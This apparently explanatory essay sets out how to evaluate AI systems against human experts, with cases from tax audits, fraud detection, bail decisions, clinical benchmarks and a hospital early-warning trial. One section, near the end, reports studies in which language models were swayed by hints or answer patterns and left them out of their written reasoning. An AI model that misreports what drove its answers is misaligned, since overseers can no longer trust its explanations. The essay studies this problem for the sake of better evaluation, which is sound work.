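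The inspectors also carried out the audits, and they presumably knew which firms they had picked. Like the SPOT officers who searched randomly chosen passengers, they may have tried harder with their own choices. Some of the gap could also come from audits that never took place. If inspectors carried out 60% of their own audits and 43% of the algorithm's, and found the same amount of evasion in each completed audit, they would still find 28% less in the algorithm's half. An evaluator therefore needs the evasion found per completed audit as well as per planned one, and ideally a separate team that audits both halves without knowing who chose each firm.

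The estimates have also changed a lot. The 2022 version found similar rates of evasion in both halves. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer reported that inspectors' audits were more likely to take place and to uncover evasion, but that the amounts were similar and the algorithm's audits were faster. Bachas and colleagues first put the shortfall at 89% in the abstract of their 2025 paper, then revised it to 47%. In January 2026, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every main result from the data and code in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a check for the World Bank. That confirms the calculations, but the estimate still warrants caution because it depends so much on the choice of method. The lower completion rate is the steadier finding, and the study is fairly good evidence that this score could not replace the inspectors.

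In another Senegalese experiment, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), the researchers varied how far officials or algorithms determined the taxable value of properties in the capital, and compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. The algorithms were more accurate than the officials, and fully rule-based valuation did better than a mixture of rules and discretion. The researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not collusion. A house does not adapt to the formula that values it. Most of what determines its price is visible from the street or in a register, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records.

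Naming a cue can help auditors use it. Jessen Hobson and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, gave experienced auditors statements by chief executives, some from companies later found to have committed fraud. The auditors judged the fraudulent companies less accurately than the honest ones. Others who had first read that signs of mental discomfort in the executives' speech can point to deception did better, and more often picked out the sentences that concerned the fraud. However, the study used only frauds that had been discovered, and executives may sound different when a fraud remains undiscovered.

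Tax authorities are adopting AI quickly. The International Growth Centre cites a survey in which 80% of them had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, reports one of the more encouraging results. It uses tax returns and audits of Italy's sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The other 90% of audits would stay the same, so inspectors would keep most of the cases where they may know something the algorithm doesn't. But the algorithm had to learn from taxpayers the inspectors had chosen to audit, and the estimate depends on how well those lessons apply to taxpayers they had passed over.

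### The frauds nobody caught

That difficulty, called selective labels, can reverse the ranking of two AI systems. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 past claims, of which 200 were fraudulent. Its investigators caught 120 of the frauds, and the insurer recorded every other claim as honest. Two models each flag 200 claims. Model A flags 100 of the caught frauds, 60 frauds that the investigators missed and 40 honest claims. Model B flags all 120 caught frauds and 80 honest claims.

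| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught frauds flagged | 100 | 120 |
| Missed frauds flagged | 60 | 0 |
| Honest claims flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Precision by the records | 50% | 60% |
| True precision | 80% | 60% |
| Share of frauds found, by the records | 83% | 100% |
| True share of frauds found | 80% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Model B has only learned to imitate the investigators and would add nothing to what they already find, yet it does better on both measures when scored against the records. Model A would find 60 new frauds, each of which counts against it as a false alarm.

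These records can also cause errors in training. A model trained on these claims gets 80 fraudulent ones labelled "honest". If the missed frauds have something in common, such as a dishonest garage that no investigator has ever suspected, the model learns to treat claims from that garage as honest. More data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

This problem gets worse as fraudsters learn what investigators look for, because those who get caught are increasingly the ones who haven't learned. A test on last year's caught frauds then measures how well a model detects fraud by people who hadn't adapted.

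### Opening files at random

The simplest remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims that nobody flagged. Suppose the insurer's investigators opened 400 files to catch their 120 frauds. The other 9,600 files contain the 80 they missed. If the insurer opens 600 of these at random, it should expect to find about five frauds. Scaling five up to all 9,600 files gives the correct figure of 80, but a count this small depends heavily on chance, and a 95% confidence interval for the number of missed frauds would run from about 26 to 187.

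The insurer can compare the models far more cheaply by sampling only the claims where they disagree with the records. Model A has 100 such claims and Model B has 80. Suppose the insurer investigates 30 from each group, chosen at random, and finds 18 frauds in A's group and none in B's. Model A's true precision is then probably between 70% and 89%, and Model B's is at most about 65%, which reverses their ranking. These 60 investigations do not measure fraud that both models missed, so the insurer still needs to sample some of the other files to estimate how much fraud remains.

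The US tax authority, the IRS, has long selected most of its audits with a model that predicts misreporting. It also audits a small random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and results from that sample can expose errors in the ordinary selection. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a mismatch between the taxpayers the IRS audits and those who underreport.

Random audits are a burden, mostly on honest people. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explores ways to choose audits that both raise money and give good population estimates, partly to avoid burdening taxpayers with poorly allocated random audits. In the study's simulations, a method that gave extra weight to uncertain cases, from which the model should learn most, audited people with high incomes more often without necessarily recovering more money. High incomes vary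 more, so the model's predictions for them are always less certain.

If a firm hides its income well enough to go undetected in a full audit, random auditing will also miss it, so the estimate of missed fraud is a minimum. To find out how much auditors overlook, an authority can have a second team repeat some audits without seeing the first team's conclusions.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

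Sometimes nobody can investigate at random. A court can't release defendants by lottery to see who commits a crime, and it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using differences in how often New York City judges release defendants.

The same method works for fraud. Suppose an insurer distributes claims at random to two investigators, who each get 1,000 claims with about 20 frauds. The cautious one opens 100 files and finds 12 frauds, while the zealous one opens 200 and finds 16. An evaluator can't score a model's choices among all 1,000 claims, because most have no reliable outcome. But the model can rank the 200 files that the zealous investigator opened, and the evaluator can keep its top 100. If these contain 15 frauds, the zealous investigator's choices and the model together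 find more frauds in 100 files than the cautious investigator did.

The comparison is fair only if the claims are distributed at random and the zealous investigator is no better than the others at spotting fraud. Otherwise the model gets credit for the investigator's skill. The method also never tests the model on claims that no investigator would open, so the insurer still needs random audits to find the dishonest garage.

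Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could reduce crime by released defendants by up to about 25% with no change in the number jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to about 42% with no increase in crime. Unlike the model, the judges saw the defendants in court, but the researchers found signs that this extra information, or the judges' mood on the day, made their decisions worse overall. The researchers also built a second model to predict what a judge would decide, and following its predictions gave better results than the judges' own decisions, much as bootstrapping does in lens model studies.

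An average over judges can hide a few who notice something the algorithm misses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations in bail cases. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. A court would make fewer mistakes overall by banning overrides than by allowing them to every judge, but a ban would lose what the better judges know. To improve on both policies, the court would have to score each judge's overrides separately, over enough cases to tell skill from luck.

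## Written benchmarks: what is lost when a case becomes text

Planting threats and auditing files at random take time and money, so most published comparisons between AI systems and experts use written cases instead. A researcher can send the same vignette to a hundred doctors and a dozen models. But whoever writes the vignette solves part of the case in doing so.

### Writing up one patient

Suppose a woman of 61 walks into a crowded emergency department and says she has indigestion. The triage nurse thinks she looks grey and is sitting oddly still. Her forehead is wet, but it is raining outside. Ten minutes later the nurse touches it and finds it cold and still wet. The woman's husband mentions that she had to stop halfway up the stairs that morning. She also has a plaster on one finger and a mild cough, and she is worried about her parking ticket.

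A doctor later writes her up as a test case: "A 61-year-old woman presents with epigastric discomfort. She is pale and diaphoretic. Her husband reports reduced exercise tolerance."

"Diaphoretic" means sweating heavily, and medical students learn to connect it with heart attacks. That one word gives a reader of the vignette the conclusion that the nurse reached only after taking ten minutes and feeling the woman's forehead to rule out the rain. The doctor also left out the finger, the cough and the parking ticket, so the reader doesn't have to work out that they are irrelevant. A student who would have left this woman in the waiting room could easily name the right diagnosis from the vignette.

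The doctor also left out her stillness, perhaps because medicine has no standard term for it, and the word "pale" does not mean quite the same thing as "grey". The vignette is therefore easier to judge than the patient where the writer noticed a cue, but harder where the writer missed one or had no word for it.

An evaluator could measure the difference by preparing each case in three versions: a video of the patient's first minutes in the department, a plain description of everything visible in it ("forehead wet and cold after ten minutes indoors, plaster on left index finger"), and the vignette. Suppose a system suspects a heart attack in 50% of such patients from the video, 65% from the plain description and 90% from the vignette. The 25-point rise from description to vignette comes from the writer's choice of cues and terms. The test would also need patients with ordinary indigestion,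 or a system could score well by suspecting a heart attack in everyone.

### What "equivalent data" takes away

*From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to compare physicians and AI fairly by giving them equivalent data. The researchers selected 404 cases from the coded fields of hospital records, and GPT-5 turned each one into a vignette. Thirty-five physicians and eight language models read the vignettes and predicted whether the patient would visit an emergency department or need an unplanned admission within 30 days. CLMBR-T, a machine-learning model trained on coded records, made the same predictions from the original data. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best language models and 0.65 for the physicians.

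The language models were working much as they usually do, but the physicians were judging patients they had not met. A physician predicting whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month can normally see whether he gets out of his chair unaided, who has come to collect him and whether he has understood what his tablets are for. Coded fields rarely contain any of this. The result fits older studies in which formulas combined recorded facts better than clinicians did. But it can't show whether physicians who had met these patients would have done worse than 0.79, because the design removed any information that only the physicians would have had.

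The data were not quite equivalent either. If GPT-5 left a laboratory value out of a vignette, only CLMBR-T could still use that value. GPT-5 was also one of the language models tested, so its input was text it had generated.

The language models' predictions correlated more closely with the physicians' (0.51 to 0.65) than CLMBR-T's did (0.37), which the researchers interpret as closer alignment with physicians' reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the language models and the physicians had read the same text. Individual physicians' AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. Three of the 35 physicians did better than CLMBR-T, but each judged only a few dozen cases, so some would do so by luck.

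Evaluators who give doctors and models the same information also have to keep the choice of cases from hinting at the diagnoses. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), four doctors received patients' records in the same order and quantity as the models did. The 80 main patients had only four diseases between them, which the doctors might have noticed, so the researchers added five patients with other conditions.

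### A language model in the emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) used real emergency records, whereas earlier studies had used composed vignettes. Its main test covered 76 randomly selected patients at a large Boston hospital. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians each read the patient's record as it stood at three moments and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists against the final diagnosis without knowing which came from the model. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

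| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. The blinding worked well. The researchers reduced every answer to a plain ranked list with abbreviations spelled out. When asked to guess the source, the two graders answered "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists.

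*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, preprint) lists what the records contained at each of three stages. The triage record included the patient's age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival and vital signs, along with the triage nurse's note, the nurse's numerical rating of urgency, and a presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, and the third added the admitting doctor's assessment and plan.

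So for the woman with indigestion, the model would probably have read "pale, diaphoretic", a high urgency rating and perhaps "possible cardiac". Its lead was largest at triage, where there was least information, but much of that information came from a nurse who had looked at the patient. From the second stage on, the model and the two physicians were reading another doctor's thinking. To measure how much these judgments helped, an evaluator could have the same graders score the presumptive diagnosis on its own, and run the model again without the nurse's note, rating and diagnosis.

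Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That is a fair answer to critics who suspect that models succeed only on tidy teaching cases, since nobody had cleaned up these records for the test. But Rodman also told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information "that a physician curates", but not at the rest of diagnosis, such as looking at patients and hearing the hesitation in their voices. The two remarks are compatible because a messy record can still consist of things that a clinician noticed and thought worth writing down.

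In the study, o1 gave better second opinions than two doctors who read the same text and, like the model, had not met the patients. The study did not score the doctors and nurses who were in the room. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text and that clinicians routinely use sounds and images as well. The sample also contained only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it can't show what the model would do with a woman who has indigestion and nothing more serious.

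The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* collects further reservations. Gustavo Carneiro, who works on medical AI, points out that the model gave second opinions and did not make emergency decisions in real time. Wei Xing, a mathematician, criticizes the lack of analysis of which patients the model got wrong, though 76 patients would not have been enough for a detailed one. The study is convincing on the narrower claim about reading records. A current model would probably do better, since o1 was already well over a year old when the study appeared.

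### Scoring with a rubric

Many expert tasks end in a letter, a plan or a piece of advice, which cannot simply be marked right or wrong as a list of diagnoses can. Evaluators usually score these with a rubric. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria. A criterion might give points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending an unsafe drug. A language model checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points.

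HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who developed it, also had physicians from the matching specialty answer every task, with web access and no time limit. The physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

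A rubric can reward only what its authors managed to write down, and experts leave out a good deal when they explain their work. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had one model insert a single error, such as a missed contraindication or a wrong dose, into each of another model's answers to benchmark questions, then scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

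The original answer and the faulty version most often got the same score. The researchers measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the rubric was no help. HealthBench reached 0.60, which would happen if, for example, the original scored higher in 25% of pairs, the faulty version scored higher in 5%, and the other 70% were ties. HealthBench Professional, with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than chance. In one illustration, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got practically the same score as the safe one.

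Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion stated the fact that the error changed. They were especially bad at catching wrong doses and thresholds, which every reviewer agreed were serious, because a rubric's author can't list every number that might be wrong. The author also can't list a cue that nobody has named, so an answer noting that the woman with indigestion is sitting too still will get no credit unless the author thought of stillness.

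Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. On a sample of pairs with tied scores, this flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been real mistakes. This kind of check can catch a wrong dose, but not an answer's failure to account for something in the patient.

Long answers have an advantage too. In another of Brodeur's experiments, which used five written patient-management cases, the model scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. According to allenlimd's letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, this 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. If a rubric gives a point for each sensible step, a model that lists twenty such steps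 will outscore a doctor who writes down only the three she would take.

One advantage of a rubric is that anyone can inspect it, find a criterion they think is wrong, and say why. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how much care can go into writing one. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two more settled disputes. Each criterion described a single behaviour, and its wording had to match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" were not interchangeable.

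Flawed rubrics may also be good enough for ranking models. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, took criteria in HealthBench Professional that bundled several requirements, split them into separate items and regraded the same answers. Scores fell by up to 2.9 points, but the order of the six models did not change. This is reassuring about bundling, but the study didn't test the effect of missing criteria. The result also doesn't justify trusting a comparison between models and physicians, who write differently from any model.

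Benchmark designers can also favour tasks that suit rubrics. *ExpertLongBench* includes only tasks that allow a well-defined rubric, which leaves out the work in which experts rely most on cues they can't state.

### Asking which answer is better

Graders can pick the better of two pieces of work without giving reasons. When attorneys did this in the legal experiment, their preferences recovered the intended order of quality far better than rubrics did. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) uses this method on a large scale. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a real product such as a legal brief, a slide presentation or a nursing care plan. Other experts from the same occupation compare a model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

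In OpenAI's first published results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The case for this method is that an expert's preference can reflect things the expert couldn't have put in a rubric. A lawyer may prefer the brief that opens with the right point, without being able to say in advance what that point would be. But the preference can also reflect fonts and layout. OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and a preference alone doesn't show which of these decided a comparison. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is also fairly noisy.

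Brodeur's team dealt with style by removing it. That works for a list of diagnoses, but the layout of a slide presentation is part of the job. An evaluator could have experts compare each pair twice, once as submitted and once with both versions in the same plain format. The pairs where the verdict changes would show how much of a model's lead depends on presentation. Alternatively, blinded experts could rate separate qualities. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kenyan study in which physicians rated answers to 507 vignettes on 11 aspects, including accuracy, safety and communication.

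Graders who see only the finished product can't give credit for noticing a cue that wasn't needed to produce it. GDPval's tasks come with instructions and files that set out what the client wants, so someone has already worked out what the job is. When OpenAI shortened the instructions and left out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse. A care plan can also read well to a nurse who has never seen the patient.

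### Agreeing with a panel

Sometimes experienced people reasonably disagree about what a new piece of information means. Medical schools test this kind of judgment with script concordance tests. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and marks how much the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors has answered the same question, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

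credit = panel members who chose this answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

For example, ten doctors are considering whether the woman with indigestion is having a heart attack, and they learn that her first electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) is normal.

| Effect on the diagnosis | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less likely) | 1 | 0.17 |
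| −1 (less likely) | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 or +2 (more likely) | 0 | 0 |

This format suits tacit knowledge better than a rubric does, because the doctors only have to weigh the fact, not explain how they weighed it. It also allows for more than one defensible answer. Its weakness is that nobody checks the panel's answers against patient outcomes. The three doctors who answered 0 may have seen many heart attacks that the first tracing missed, but they would still get half credit, and so would a model that had learned to agree with them.

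McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on 750 such questions in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67.8%. The models often matched or beat medical students but fell short of senior trainees and experienced physicians. They chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. They may overreact to new facts, but the pattern may also partly reflect the scoring, since panelists' answers tend to cluster near the middle and extreme answers lose points whether or not they are right. Newer models may well score higher.

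Panels may also disagree because the text leaves something out. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Who the physicians were made little difference. Compared with cases where nothing was uncertain, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain.

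Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is still worth checking for when a panel splits. Before concluding that the medical question itself is unsettled, the evaluator can ask the panelists what else they would want to know, add it to the case and see whether they converge.

Some disagreements are about values, and more information won't resolve them. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment for decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first when there are too few medics. Its approach is to describe how a particular person decides, measure how closely an algorithm's choices match, and test whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents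 62 triage scenarios built for this kind of work. The possible choices differ on six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion, and the researchers check whether a model can be steered towards or away from each.

Matching an algorithm to a particular person keeps its policy coherent, which matching a panel's average may not. If half the medics would treat the most badly injured casualty first and the other half the one most likely to survive, the average doesn't represent any of them. But a close match doesn't show whether the person reads injuries well. If a medic overlooks the early signs of internal bleeding, the best-matched algorithm would overlook them too, and the medic would probably trust it. An evaluator therefore has to test the medical judgment separately, on casualties whose injuries are known.

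### Explaining a concept and noticing when it applies

Linda could have listed the signs of infection, but she didn't recognize them in Melissa. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether language models have a similar problem in professional work. The benchmark has 223 tasks in areas such as contract negotiation, fraud analysis and clinical pharmacy. In each task, the model gets ordinary documents and must produce an ordinary piece of work, but the obvious approach is wrong.

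In one task, a company receives an offer to buy it, with a 48-hour deadline and a clause that bars it from talking to other buyers for 60 days. Many models calculate the company's value and compare it with the offer. An experienced adviser would see that a buyer in such a hurry probably thinks the company is worth more than the offer. In another task, a manager wants a plan for an underperforming employee, and the documents show that the employee is a protected whistleblower.

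A model that misses the central point scores zero, however good the rest of its answer is. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed this check on 27.9% of the tasks in April 2026. Models that failed still met about half of the other criteria, so they were producing competent work on the wrong problem. Different models recognised different things, and on 44 tasks exactly one of the top eight models found the solution.

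Maloo reports that the same models explain the relevant concept correctly when asked about it directly. The 27.9% measures only unprompted performance. To measure the gap between unprompted and prompted performance, an evaluator could run every task again with one added line, such as "consider what the deadline reveals about the buyer", and compare the pass rates.

The way Maloo prepared the documents is a good model for anyone writing vignettes. Early versions gave the answer away. For example, a contract summary called certain terms "surprisingly loose", and a fraud case file had already sorted the suspicious patterns from the doubtful ones. Maloo replaced these with the raw terms and transactions. He also rewrote facts that stood out by their phrasing or position, so that a model couldn't find the decisive fact just by looking for the odd sentence. For the woman with indigestion, this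 would mean writing "forehead wet" and putting the plaster and the cough back in.

KWBench's documents contain all the facts a practitioner would need, so it tests whether a model recognises what a cue means, not whether it has access to the cue. The rubric treats one reading of each situation as correct. Practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism, but a cue can have other meanings. For example, a short deadline can mean that the buyer's financing is about to expire. The pass rate of experienced advisers who had not seen the tasks before would show how much of the shortfall comes from the models and how much from the benchmark's choice of reading.

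### From the test paper to the laboratory bench

A further problem with written tests of practical know-how is that someone can know what to do and still fail to do it. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Much of the knowledge it covers is usually learned through lab work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

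In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Some of the 153 participants could use language models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

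Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range rules out a very large effect from the models available in mid-2025 but still allows for a useful one.

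The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A written question about a failed experiment already describes what went wrong, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details to tell the model, and carry out its advice with little practice. The novice may also misunderstand or ignore a good answer. A high written score is therefore a reason to run a practical trial, not a substitute for one. Both studies used models from 2025, so current models need new trials as well as new tests.

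### Whether an explanation shows which cues a model used

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not list the cues they used. People's explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable, as shown by the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

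Models trained to reason at length are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but not reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The hints were artificial, and a model may mention a patient's symptoms more often than a clue it was perhaps not supposed to use. Still, an evaluator can't conclude that a model ignored a cue just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

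Requiring an explanation can also change the answer. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse at when they think aloud. One task was to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules. People often learn to recognise such strings without being able to state the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was up to 36 percentage points less accurate on this task than GPT-4o answering directly. Models also became worse at matching faces when they reasoned in words first, much as witnesses who described a bank robber became worse at recognising him.

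On three other tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate, reasoning did not consistently harm the models, probably because they don't share people's limits on memory and attention. Newer models may also have overcome some of these difficulties. But an evaluator testing a task like Darlene's glance should run the system with and without written reasoning before concluding that the system can't detect the cue.

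Removing one cue at a time, as in the mammogram experiments, is a better way to find out which cues a model relied on. In the vignette of the woman with indigestion, one version could omit "diaphoretic" and another the husband's remark. The model should answer each version several times, since its answers vary from run to run. If the model says it based its diagnosis on the husband's remark, but the diagnosis changes only when "diaphoretic" is removed, the model has named the wrong cue.

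## Trials and monitoring: AI systems in working hospitals

Unlike a written test case, which is complete before the test begins, a patient's record on a ward keeps growing, and what nurses and doctors add to it can show what they suspect. A nurse who can't say why a patient worries her may still take his blood pressure three times in a morning. An AI system can use such entries to warn the rest of the team, but they can also make the system look much better at spotting illness than it is.

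### Finding worry in a chart

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), warns hospital staff about adult patients who may be getting worse. It relies mainly on expert-behaviour signals. It uses how often nurses record a measurement, not the value they record (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*).

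The version described has 15 features based on what nurses do, including how often they recorded a heart rate, added a comment to a reading, gave an as-needed drug or withheld a scheduled one. The system counts each action separately for common and uncommon times, because a temperature taken outside the normal round is more likely to reflect a nurse's own decision. Another 21 features come from the content of nursing notes, such as chest pain or "general concern", so the system also uses some concerns that nurses have put into words. Four more describe timing, such as the hour and the day of the week.

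Rossetti (2024) gives two examples in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the published report of the CONCERN trial. In one, a nurse checks a patient's vital signs every two hours, although the ward requires checks only every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A rate of 60 is normal for most adults, so an alarm with fixed limits would not go off.

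Every hour, CONCERN processes the last 24 hours of the record and displays a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Every nurse and doctor on the team sees the icon when they log in and can click it to see which factors produced it. Nurses don't have to enter anything new.

CONCERN depends on a nurse who has started to worry. Linda charted Melissa as a healthy infant, so a similar system for newborns would probably have shown green for most of the night. Darlene phoned the physician soon after she noticed something. The system is more likely to help when a nurse is uneasy for hours without calling anyone, or when she calls and the doctor isn't convinced.

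CONCERN's developers often say that it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other warning systems. That figure comes from comparing probabilities. The chance of a serious event 48 hours after a red icon was about the same as the chance 6 hours after a high score on MEWS or NEWS, two scores based on vital signs. This does not mean that the icon typically turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose.

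The serious events in that comparison also included calls to the rapid response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and is more likely to call the team, so CONCERN may partly have been predicting what nurses would do next. For that reason, a trial that measures deaths is a better test of the system.

### A trial on 74 hospital units

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report such a trial in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint of the paper that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals either to display the icon or to continue as usual. Assigning whole units rather than individual patients is called cluster randomisation. The icon is meant to change how a team works together,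 and a team would struggle to use it for some patients and ignore it for others.

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems between 2020 and 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The hazard ratios in the table compare the risk of each event at any moment with the risk under usual care, after adjusting for factors including age, other illnesses and time in intensive care.

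| First serious event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173, a reduction of about 9%, although the preprint's summary gives 11.2%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

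The adjusted hazard ratio, applied to the usual-care death rate, implies one life saved for roughly every 300 patients in the CONCERN group, which would be a very large benefit from displaying an icon. The unadjusted death rates in NEJM Clinician, 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, would mean one life saved for every 250 patients. The adjustment allows for the fact that, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die.

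A bigger concern is that the analysis counted only each patient's first serious event. If a patient moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later, the trial recorded a transfer and no death. CONCERN increased such transfers, so more deaths may have gone uncounted among its patients. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than the same patients would have had under usual care. Uncounted deaths could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely, but they may explain some of it.

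Columbia University's web page for the project, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, lists a follow-up analysis of 1,013 unplanned transfers from ordinary wards to intensive care. Patients from wards with CONCERN were less likely to die after the transfer. This fits the developers' explanation that these patients reached intensive care earlier, when treatment could do more. However, the death rate would also be lower if CONCERN's icon led doctors to transfer more patients who were less ill, even if nobody's treatment improved.

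The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. An early warning might prompt a doctor to discuss dying with a patient sooner, and a patient who then chose such an order would be excluded from the analysis. The researchers could address both problems by counting every death in hospital among patients admitted to the units, regardless of what happened before the death.

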